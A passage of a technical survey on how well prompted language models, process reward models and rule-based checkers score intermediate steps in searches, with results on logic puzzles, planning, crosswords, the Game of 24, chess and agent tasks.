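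| Task | Whole solution | Step by step | Step by step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Tracking objects | 62.3% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 10.3% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| Average | 39.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% |

Step-by-step judging does poorly partly because the judge rejects correct steps. GPT-4 passed 98% of the correct bracket solutions when it read them whole, 79% when it judged each step, and 14% when it also reasoned about each step. If a judge wrongly rejects each correct step with probability f, a correct solution of n steps passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The bracket solutions average 24.5 steps, so a pass rate of 79% corresponds to f ≈ 1% and a pass rate of 14% to f ≈ 8%. A judge that accepts 92% of correct steps would therefore prune most long correct solutions.

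Tyen and colleagues also trained a classifier from PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, to mark steps as right or wrong. For each task, they trained the classifier on the other four tasks and compared it with Unicorn when Unicorn was given whole solutions. The last two columns add Unicorn's step-by-step results from the same paper.

| Task left out of training | Small classifier | Unicorn, whole solution | Unicorn, step by step | Unicorn, with reasoning |
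|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 14.0% |
| Tracking objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| Arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| Brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | 14.4% | 17.9% |
| Average | 25.1% | 13.9% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

The classifier beat whole-solution prompting on four of the five tasks, and by 11 points on average. But the classifier judges one step at a time, so step-by-step prompting is the fairer comparison, and the classifier's average lead over that is about one point. It is still a good result for a small model to match a much larger one on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4, prompted step by step, beat the classifier on every task. The classifier learned from labels of step correctness, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics trained on outcomes.

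### Reasoning models as judges of logic

The claim in Tyen and colleagues' title no longer holds for reasoning models on these tasks. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran BIG-Bench Mistake on newer models:

| Model | Word sorting | Tracking objects | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Brackets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
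| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 62.3% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 17.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 2.8% | 82.9% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 15.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 50.8% | 83.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 65.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.2% | 94.6% | 66.9% | 90.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 83.7% |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size, so the 18-point gap probably comes from training to reason at length. Nearly all of the gap is in word sorting, brackets and logical deduction. Word sorting was the hardest task even for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

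In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway through their own correct solutions to a set of problems, 326 of them in logic. They inserted false steps, made-up facts or irrelevant text, and sampled eight continuations from each altered solution. In most conditions, for nearly every problem, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer. As with the damaged word problems that Aravindan and Kejriwal used, a false step did not necessarily mean a low value. The sample favours recovery, though, because it includes only problems that all the tested models could solve.

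Logic problems in ordinary language are harder to judge. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first error in 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, then scored judges as ProcessBench does. The logic column below shows the average over the five kinds of logic problem.

| Scorer | Method | ProcessBench | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, extended reasoning | prompted | 84.4 | 63.8 |
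| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | prompted | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning | prompted | 75.7 | 39.7 |
| VersaPRM, 8B | trained on several subjects | 51.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen team's 72B PRM | trained on mathematics | 78.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen team's 7B PRM | trained on mathematics | 73.5 | 25.7 |

The best prompted model leads the best mathematics PRM by 6 points on ProcessBench and by 30 on logic, though the prompted models had the advantage of reading whole solutions. VersaPRM beats a PRM nine times its size on logic despite scoring 27 points lower on mathematics, so much of what a PRM learns seems specific to its subject. Formal-style deduction was difficult for all the models, with Gemini scoring 50.1, the 72-billion-parameter PRM 36.7 and VersaPRM 11.3.

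Prompted models and trained PRMs made different kinds of mistakes. On faulty solutions across science and logic, the four strongest PRMs missed the first error 53% of the time and flagged an earlier, sound step 23% of the time. The four strongest prompted models, without extended reasoning, missed the first error 27% of the time and flagged an earlier step 29% of the time. GPT-5.5 flagged a sound step before the first error in 42% of faulty solutions. In a search that prunes, PRMs like these would tend to keep bad branches and waste effort on them, while a judge like GPT-5.5 would tend to cut off good ones.

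### Reasoning via Planning

These logic and planning tests measure judgement alone. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* used LLaMA-33B, an open Meta model, for every role in a Monte Carlo tree search with prompted scores. On PrOntoQA, a state was the latest fact and a step was the choice of a rule. The model derived the new fact and then answered whether the step was correct. The probability of "Yes" was the reward. The search scored each step by the highest average reward found on any path through it, so later steps could lower an earlier step's score.

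| Method, 500 problems | Right answers | Right proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One written solution | 87.8% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote over 20 solutions | 89.8% | – |
| Search with 20 iterations | 94.2% | 78.8% |

Proof accuracy is a better measure than answer accuracy, because random guessing gets half of the true-or-false answers right. The 14-point gain in proof accuracy is about five standard errors, so the method as a whole clearly helped. How much of the gain came from the prompted reward is unknown, because Hao and colleagues didn't run the same search on PrOntoQA with a random or constant reward.

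They also didn't run a trained critic under the same conditions. Feng and colleagues' critic-guided search answered 94.4% of PrOntoQA problems correctly, but it used a different, fine-tuned policy, so the similar figures don't show that the two scorers are equally good.

Hao and colleagues varied the reward for Blocksworld. With 20 iterations and their standard reward (log-probability and goal conditions), the search solved all of the two-move problems, 88% of the four-move problems and 42% of the six-move problems. Without search, the same model solved 17%, 2% and 0%, respectively.

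| Reward used in the search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Model's own verdict on the step | 14% |
| Goal conditions met | 21% |
| Log-probability of the move | 46% |
| Log-probability and goal conditions | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

The 88% matches the result for the 57 four-move problems. If the ablation used those, adding the model's own verdict to the standard reward solved only two more problems. One likely reason is that the search offered only legal moves, which left few incorrect steps to reject.

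Counting the goal conditions already met helps, but it can mislead. In one problem, the model first put the orange block on the red one, which met one condition but made the other impossible to meet without undoing the move. The search recovered because it could return to an earlier state and try another path.

The method still had limits with better models. *PlanU* (2025) ran it on a version of Blocksworld with an uncertain environment. Across four groups of problems, success rates ranged from 23% to 100% with GPT-4.1 and from 24% to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

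### GPT-4 as a checker of plans and colourings

A model's approval can be worse than no information. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge 500 finished solutions in each of several domains. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of the actions and conditions disguised. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the paper's counts.

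| Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Share of all solutions that were right | Share of accepted solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 24% | 17% |
| Graph colouring, reasoning first | 10.7% | 60.2% | 24% | 53% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 31% | 67% |
| Blocksworld, reasoning first | 7.6% | 23.9% | 31% | 82% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 21% | 60% (3 of 5) |

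When GPT-4 approved a colouring without reasoning first, the colouring was less likely to be right than one picked at random. Overall accuracy conceals this. GPT-4 was right about 72.4% of the colourings, but a checker that rejected everything would have been right about 76.4%. (For Blocksworld, the paper gives an accuracy of 71.8%, although its two error rates imply 82.4%.)

GPT-4's false rejection rate rose from 15.5% on the ordinary puzzle to 97.1% on the disguised one, even though both have the same rules. GPT-4 was evidently relying more on familiar words than on the stated rules.

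Stechly and colleagues then let GPT-4 propose solutions to 100 problems per domain, for up to 15 rounds, until a checker accepted one. The checker was either GPT-4 itself or a program that is always right.

| Method | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checker | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program checks, reports only right or wrong | 38% | 60% | 10% |
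| Program checks, names the first error | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program checks 15 separate attempts, no feedback | 40% | 68% | 9% |

Checking its own work helped GPT-4 only in Blocksworld, where its approval was evidence that a plan was correct. In graph colouring, replacing GPT-4's verdicts with the checking program's raised success from 2% to 38%. When GPT-4 reasoned before giving its verdict, its overall accuracy on the 500 prepared colourings rose from 72.4% to 77.6%, but the self-checking loop solved no colouring problems.

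Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little as long as the checker is sound. Results in two of the three domains fit that conclusion. The exception is Blocksworld, where the model solved 27 more problems per hundred when the feedback named the first error than when it was only "wrong", a gap of more than four standard errors.

Newer models need less help with ordinary Blocksworld. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 88% of 50 problems on the first attempt, which leaves a scorer little to improve. But GPT-5.5's early flags on LSR-Ben show that false rejection still occurs.

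### Rule-based checkers and planners

A program can replace the language model as judge wherever the rules are written down. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a checker that tests whether each line is a well-formed action, whether each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it, and whether the goal holds at the end. A search can apply the first two tests to an unfinished plan. They are error-free and need no training data or model calls.

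But these two tests measure only whether each step is correct. A rule-based checker would accept both "Sally is an arthropod" and "Sally is six-legged". To find out which can still lead to the answer, the program has to search ahead, which is the job of a *planner*.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* used a planner to grade nearly a million moves in 11 planning domains:

| Move | Grade |
|---|---|
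| Illegal | 0 |
| Legal, but the goal becomes unreachable | 0.25 |
| Legal, but the shortest plan from there revisits an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not on any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| On a shortest plan | 1 |

These grades separate dead ends from useful legal moves, which labels of step correctness can't do, but they aren't values. If the goal is unreachable, the value is 0 for every policy, but a move graded 0.5 may have a value near 1 for a policy that can still reach the goal after a detour. A developer who wants to prune with a critic trained on such grades should first check the grades against rollouts.

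Pisano and Navigli trained the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM further on these moves. Its F1 for finding the first error rose from 44.0 to 92.1 in the training domains, and from 17.3 to 90.3 in a domain they had left out of training. The retrained PRM still rejected 14% of the error-free sequences in the training domains, where a rule-based checker would reject none. They did not test a prompted model on these sequences, so there is no direct comparison of a prompted model, a trained PRM and a rule-based checker.

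Adding planning data to the training of the process reward model (PRM) barely helped on logic problems in ordinary language. On Sun and colleagues' five kinds of logic problem, the PRM with planning data averaged 27.1, compared with 25.7 for the original PRM. The planning steps follow fixed templates, so part of what the PRM learned may be how to read those templates.

A trained scorer can also use information that doesn't appear in a model's answers. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on valid plans may distinguish valid from invalid actions internally even when their output probabilities don't. A small classifier that reads the internal activations could detect an invalid action that scoring by probability would miss. Checking actions directly against the rules is simpler if validity is the only concern.

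*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that developers have mostly used VAL, a standard plan checker, to filter finished plans, repair them or clean datasets. The paper instead uses VAL's verdicts to train the policy. The same verdicts could serve as outcome labels for a critic. During a search, the program can remove illegal moves, so the critic or prompted estimator only has to rank the legal ones. Both should be tested on that narrower job, because a scorer that is good at spotting illegal moves, like the model's own verdict in Blocksworld, may add very little once those moves are removed.

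## Evidence from word and board games

Scoring a position in a game means looking further ahead than in most planning puzzles, and often accounting for an opponent. For small games without chance or hidden information, a program can compute perfect play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests language models on such games and reports that they fall short of perfect play whichever opponent they face. Chess is too large to solve, but engines such as Stockfish play so much better than people that researchers treat their evaluations as correct. An engine's evaluation is close to the value of a position when both players are near-perfect, but it may be wrong for a weaker policy.

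### A crossword search that discarded the answer

In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 mini crosswords, each a 5×5 grid with five clues across and five down. GPT-4 proposed words for the open clues, and a depth-first search tried the most confident proposal first. After each new word, the program turned the letters on the board into a pattern for every open clue and prompted GPT-4 to judge whether any word could fit. If GPT-4 labeled any clue "impossible", the search abandoned that board and every board that would have built on it. After at most 100 steps, the program output the deepest board it had reached.

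| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no search | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% on average |
| Search with pruning | 78% | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Same search, best board picked by an oracle | 82.4% | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |

The search sometimes pruned wrongly. One answer was "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", but GPT-4 took it for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues switched pruning off, the search found the correct solutions to four puzzles but output only one of them. The search with pruning had missed three of those four.

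Pruning still helped overall. With it, the search reached seven correct boards instead of four and got more words right, presumably because it spent fewer of its 100 steps on hopeless boards. These differences are uncertain with only 20 puzzles, but the three missed solutions show that false rejection kept the search from solving some puzzles.

The pruning rule is likely to reject correct boards, because it keeps a board only if every open clue passes. If GPT-4 wrongly rejects each fillable clue 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of keeping a correct board with nine open clues is 0.95⁹, or 63%. The program then repeats the check after the next word.

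Rare words are a bigger problem than random errors, because GPT-4 will probably reject a rare word however many times the program asks. Crossing words could in principle fill in "agend" letter by letter, but every board along the way would have to pass a check. Yao and colleagues suggest letting the model look words up. A search could also move rejected boards to the back of the queue instead of deleting them, so that a wrong verdict would only delay the search.

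### Checking Game of 24 verdicts against a solver

In the Game of 24, a program can list every state from which the game can still be won, so it could check each of a prompted judge's verdicts directly. No published study appears to report such a check state by state. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*. They labeled steps as viable or not with an exhaustive solver, used the labels to build artificial proposers and scorers of known accuracy, and paired each with real models. With an artificial proposer, models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters did almost equally well as scorers.

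They also ran searches with real models in both roles. With Llama 3 70B proposing the steps, the share of right answers was:

| Scorer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None (written reasoning) | 10.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 10.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 33.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 33.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at proposing steps but not at judging them. The claim about proposing steps agrees with the results of swapping GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original Tree of Thoughts experiments. The claim about judging is less certain, because two scorers can lead to the same success rate while making different mistakes.

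The prompt may also have hidden a difference. It had only three examples. The only one labeled "impossible" was a pair of numbers, 11 and 12, and the only dead state with three numbers, 5, 7 and 8, was labeled "likely". A model of any size that follows these examples closely will label many dead three-number states "likely".

Reasoning models have also rejected winnable games. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of games and 27% of a harder one. Its arithmetic was sound, but it often failed to find a solution and wrongly concluded that none existed. Three other reasoning models from early 2025 did not do much better on the harder set. These results are for starting positions, where the search is longest, so they don't give the error rate on states with two or three numbers left.

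A direct test would take little work. A developer can take 100 games that don't appear in the prompt, list every state after one and two steps, and have a solver mark each as winnable or dead. The solver should use exact fractions. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which leaves 8 and 1/3 after two steps. If the program shows the model 0.33 instead of 1/3, the division gives 24.24, and the model would be right to answer "impossible". The solver must also allow pairs of equal numbers. Chen and colleagues' pseudocode skips these pairs, so it would mark 12 and 12 as dead.

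The prompted model then scores each state, with and without written trials. Three results are worth reporting separately for two-number and three-number states: the share of winnable states it labels "impossible", the share of dead states it labels "sure", and how often it scores a winnable state above a dead sibling. If it labels about 10% of 400 winnable states "impossible", the standard error of that share is about 1.5 percentage points. The error will be somewhat larger in practice because states from the same game resemble each other.

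Suppose 20% of the states are winnable, and the model labels 10% of the winnable states and 60% of the unwinnable ones "impossible". Pruning the states labeled "impossible" raises the share of winnable states from 20% to 36%. But if a game has only one winning path, that path survives two rounds of pruning only 81% of the time.

In Feng and colleagues' search, a trained critic beat prompted GPT-3.5 by 44 points on this game. Scoring the same states with the critic would help explain why. If the critic separates winnable from dead states much better than GPT-3.5, it has learned something about the game that would help any policy. If the two are about equal at that, the critic's advantage must lie in ranking the winnable states, which rollouts from those states could confirm. The solver can't test this ranking, because it measures whether a win is reachable from a state and not the state's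 value.

### How well prompted models rate chess positions

Engines rate chess positions in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. The chess site Lichess converts a score of c centipawns to a winning chance of

100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)),

so 0 corresponds to 50%, +100 to 59% and +400 to 81%.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models for centipawn scores and compared them with Stockfish's. The average error ranged from 330 centipawns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 736 for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a level position, an error of 330 can change the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 77%. On positions from the openings of ordinary games, the best two models were off by only about 113 centipawns. But most openings are close to level, so a scorer that always answers 0 would be a useful baseline.

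In a search, the difference in score between neighbouring positions matters more than the score of any one position. Hu and colleagues also had the models score pairs of positions one move apart, chosen so that Stockfish's scores differed by at least 80 centipawns. GPT-5.1, the best model on this test, was off by 298 centipawns on average in estimating the size of the change, so its scores would not reliably show small differences between moves.

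Of the six models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering. It came fifth in accuracy, but it also ran out of space in 144 calls. These results can't show whether reasoning helps, because only one model reasoned and the models differ in other ways.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the models gave equivalent positions the same score. Without pawns or castling, turning the board by 180° doesn't change who is winning, but no model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other on more than 10.6% of 500 such pairs. Many answers called the rotated position illegal, often claiming that one side had two kings. Describing a position in words instead of chess notation made much less difference, and GPT-5.1's scores stayed within 300 centipawns on 97% of those pairs. A developer without a chess engine can easily run this kind of test, and it can reveal errors that a model would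 repeat if it scored the same position again.

In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) gave models the easier task of choosing Stockfish's score from five options: −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5, the best model on the benchmark overall, was right about 40% of the time when it reasoned first. It scored 97% on questions about the rules and the pieces on the board. Across all question types, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 points. GPT-5's errors included misread boards and false claims that a puzzle had no answer. Listing the pieces in the prompt improved the results considerably.

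### Choosing a move

Reasoning makes a large difference to play. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Part of this gap comes from differences in how well the models followed the instructions for making a move.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest comparison of prompted and trained models. Its trained model, QUEEN, has 4 billion parameters and joins a general language model to Leela, a small neural network trained for chess. QUEEN writes an explanation and then names a move. The prompted models ran at a high reasoning setting. The test counts a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice.

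| Model | Method | No mistake, tactical puzzles | No mistake, ordinary positions | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | trained | 91.6% | 97.1% | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | prompted | 82.5% | 89.0% | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | prompted | 81.9% | 86.8% | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | prompted | 53.5% | 73.6% | 1822 |
| C1-4B | trained | 43.2% | 38.8% | lost all 32 games |

Each set has 1,000 positions, so QUEEN's nine-point lead over Gemini on tactical puzzles is about six standard errors. The ratings are less precise because they are based on 32 games per model.

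Small differences in accuracy per move add up over a game. If mistakes were independent, a player who avoids them on 97.1% of moves would play 40 moves without a mistake in 31% of games. A player who avoids them on 89.0% of moves would do so in 1% of games.

The two models were much closer when Bhaskar and colleagues checked the whole line of play each one predicted. On tactical puzzles, 68.8% of QUEEN's lines and 66.9% of Gemini's contained no mistakes, a difference that could be due to chance. A prompted model that reasons at length can evidently calculate some lines well, even if it picks the wrong first move more often.

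Training a language model on chess was not enough by itself to match the prompted models. C1-4B, a model of similar size to QUEEN that learned from chess explanations, did far worse. An early version of QUEEN avoided mistakes on 73.9% of the tactical puzzles. Replacing the Leela network, which had already learned to evaluate chess positions, with a description of the board in words reduced the figure to 9.7%, so most of QUEEN's early skill depended on that network.

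### Good moves with bad values

A model can learn to choose better moves while its ratings of positions get worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to discuss candidate moves, state a win rate for each and then choose one. The model first learned to imitate worked examples. From that point, Kim and colleagues trained two separate versions with different rewards, and they tested all three models on positions from chess puzzles:

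| Training | Found the best move | Average error in win rate | Chose its own highest-rated move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Imitation, then rewards for good moves only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then rewards for good moves and accurate statements | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding the model only for its move more than doubled the share of best moves but made its stated win rates less accurate, because the reward did not penalise wrong win rates. With a Llama model of the same size, the error rose to 73.2 points. Answering 50% for every position would have given a smaller error, since that answer is never off by more than 50 points. A developer who wants scores for a search should therefore test the accuracy of the scores rather than how well the model plays.

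Kim and colleagues corrected the win rates by checking them against Stockfish during training, without reducing move accuracy. This required a reliable value for every position, which is easy to get in chess but hard to get for a written proof.

### Models trained on engine values

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model entirely on games written as text. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with a value for each, without reasoning first. The training values came from Stockfish for chess and from specialised programs for Connect Four and the board game Hex. These values are more precise than the outcome labels in Feng and colleagues' chess-endgame experiment, because each comes from an engine's analysis instead of the result of one game.

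The model divides values into 64 levels and assigns each level a probability. Choosing moves by the probability-weighted average of the levels, instead of the most likely level, raised its chess rating from 2875 to 2923. As with prompted scores, the average separates moves that would otherwise tie.

Schultz and colleagues then used the values in Monte Carlo tree search, where 2,000 simulations per move raised the chess rating to 3209. That gain corresponds to an expected score of 84% against the same model without search. These ratings use a different scale from QUEEN's, so the two models aren't directly comparable. Memorised positions can't explain the results, since almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of the model's games had appeared in training.

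The benefit of trained values varied greatly between games. The baseline below is a tree search that scores positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Its rating is set to 0 in each game.

| Player | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with random playouts, 100 simulations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained model, no search | 1317 | 98 | 713 |
| Trained model with search, 100 simulations | 1435 | 342 | 884 |
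| Trained model with search, 500 simulations | 1592 | 445 | 1048 |

In chess, the trained model without search would beat the baseline almost every time, but in Connect Four its 98-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 64%. Random playouts provide a good deal of information about a Connect Four position because the game is short, but in chess they provide very little about who would win with sensible play.

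### When general knowledge is enough

Prompted scores work best when judging a state requires common knowledge or a short calculation. Most crossword answers are ordinary words, and a model can check every way of combining two numbers in the Game of 24. In chess, a prompted reasoning model usually knows the rules and avoids most serious mistakes. If a missing fact causes the errors, as with "agend", adding a dictionary or a rule checker is simpler than training a critic.

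A trained value function becomes worthwhile when the difference between two states appears only many moves later. The rules of chess are not enough for a model to judge which of two quiet moves is better, and GPT-5's results on *ChessQA* suggest that extended reasoning only partly makes up for this. But training a value function requires labels, and Schultz and colleagues say their method is limited by the supply of games and of engines to label them.

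A new game has neither. For such a game, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses prompts that describe the unfamiliar board game and request the first player's chance of winning, "assuming both players play reasonably". This phrase specifies a vague policy, so the answer should be close to a value. A developer can compare the answers with the results of complete games between copies of the policy. If the prompted scores rank positions poorly, those games supply the first outcome labels for a critic.

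## How accurate a score must be to help

How accurate a score must be depends on how the search uses it and on what the developer would otherwise do with the same computation. GPT-4's verdicts improved the crossword search even though they made it discard three solutions, but in graph colouring GPT-4 did worse with its verdicts than when it gave a single answer.

### Scorers with a chosen error rate

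A simulated scorer lets researchers vary accuracy while holding everything else fixed. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) built such scorers for two kinds of task. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied the Game of 24.) The policy, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems.

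The simulated scorer is given the right result and returns the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. On GSM8K, s is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. At τ = 0.9, the scorer therefore scores a right program above a wrong one 81% of the time, ties them 18% of the time and reverses them 1% of the time. If ties are broken at random, it picks the right program 90% of the time.

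Chen and colleagues used the scores in three ways. *Re-ranking* is best-of-N with five finished programs. In *iterative correction*, the policy revises its best program for up to ten rounds. Their *tree search*, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, adds one line or clause at a time. After each addition, the policy completes the program several times, and the new step gets the highest score among the completions, so the scorer judges only finished programs. In a preliminary trial, language models did poorly at judging unfinished ones.

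At τ = 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 0.9 its success rose sharply and it began to overtake them, which is the source of the often-quoted 90% threshold. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long. With a perfect scorer, the success rates were:

| Task | One program | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
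| Bird | 16.0% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% (100 problems) |

Even here, tree search's lead over re-ranking was statistically significant only on Spider.

Tree search needs such an accurate scorer partly because it takes the highest score. Suppose all five completions of a step are wrong. The chance that at least one of them gets a score of 1 is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% when the scorer's accuracy τ is 0.8, 41% when it is 0.9 and 5% when it is 0.99. A search that averaged the five scores would tolerate more errors.

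Real scorers did worse than the simulation would suggest. Given a correct and an incorrect query from Spider, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the correct one 67% of the time, and 90% of the time once it also saw what each query returned. The accuracy of a CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned to judge queries rose from 70% to 88.5%. Even with these improved scorers, tree search solved slightly fewer problems than re-ranking, 66.0% against 67.0% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 67.5% against 70.3% with the fine-tuned model. One likely reason is that the simulated scorer makes independent errors, whereas a real one tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs. GPT-4-Turbo, the only real scorer above the threshold, reached 93.8% on GSM8K pairs but was too expensive to run in the searches.

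### Whether 90% holds elsewhere

The figure comes from a simulation with a small 2023 policy, five samples and a search that takes maximums. Nobody appears to have repeated the simulation with reasoning models. Other work suggests that the threshold depends on the search method, the length of the solution and the number of samples.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which a fairly accurate score is useless. A solution consists of many choices between 0 and 1, and its reward is the share of 1s. With correct scores, the paper's sampler picks 1 about 73% of the time. If each state instead gets the score of the state before it, no score is wrong by more than a factor of two. But the two options at each step share the same previous state, so they get the same score, and the sampler picks 1 only half the time.

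The late score still indicates whether the *previous* choice was good, so a search that can step back can use it. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method that moves forwards or backwards at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, the damage doesn't grow with the length of the solution, whereas it can when the sampler only moves forwards.

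Drawing more samples can also turn a helpful critic into a harmful one. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested beam search with critics trained on outcomes or on rollout labels. It measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. The table shows the coverage lead, in percentage points, of search with the outcome-trained critic over plain repeated sampling, on MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

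| Problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

With one solution, the critic directs the policy towards a good path. With 32, repeated sampling tries many different paths, while the beam may have dropped every good one early. Yu and colleagues examined the failed searches on GSM8K and MATH and found that in 77% to 89% of them, the critic had rejected a workable partial solution. Coverage favours repeated sampling because it doesn't require picking the right answer out of the 32, but it is the relevant measure when a program can check the answers.

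In agent tasks, a judge can help even when its accuracy is well below 90%. Kang and colleagues tested TMAX-9B, which agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on only 59% of pairs. It completed 54.8% of runs when it chose among eight commands at every step, and choosing among three finished runs instead gave 55.1%. After training on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, its agreement rose to 75% and choosing commands gave 57.1%, the same as choosing among five finished runs. Stepwise selection thus matched re-ranking at a much lower accuracy than in Chen and colleagues' simulation. However, agreement with a stronger model isn't the same as accuracy, and many of the disputed pairs may have been nearly equal in value.

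Re-ranking still helps on newer tasks, particularly where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the open model GLM-4.5 got 35.7% right with a majority vote over eight searches. Adding 24 more searches took about 560 extra tool calls and raised this to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers instead, and weighting the vote accordingly, took about 100 extra calls and raised it to 45%.

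### A weaker condition

To be worth using at all, a score only has to make the policy's choices better on average. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, state this as a condition. At each turn, the policy π proposes N actions and a selector picks one to carry out. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that π succeeds if it takes action a in state s and then continues alone. The *advantage* of the action is

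A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is positive if the action is better than what π would do on average. Write π_N for the policy with the selector and d for the distribution of states that π_N visits. Then π_N succeeds at least as often as π if

E[A(s, a)] ≥ 0, with s drawn from d and a chosen by π_N.

The reason is easiest to see without the lower weight that the general version gives later states. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, and each action has only one possible result, the advantage of an action in state s is the change in value it causes, V(next state) − V(s). Adding these changes over a whole run cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final outcome minus V at the start. Averaged over runs, the sum of the selected actions' advantages therefore equals the gain in the success rate.

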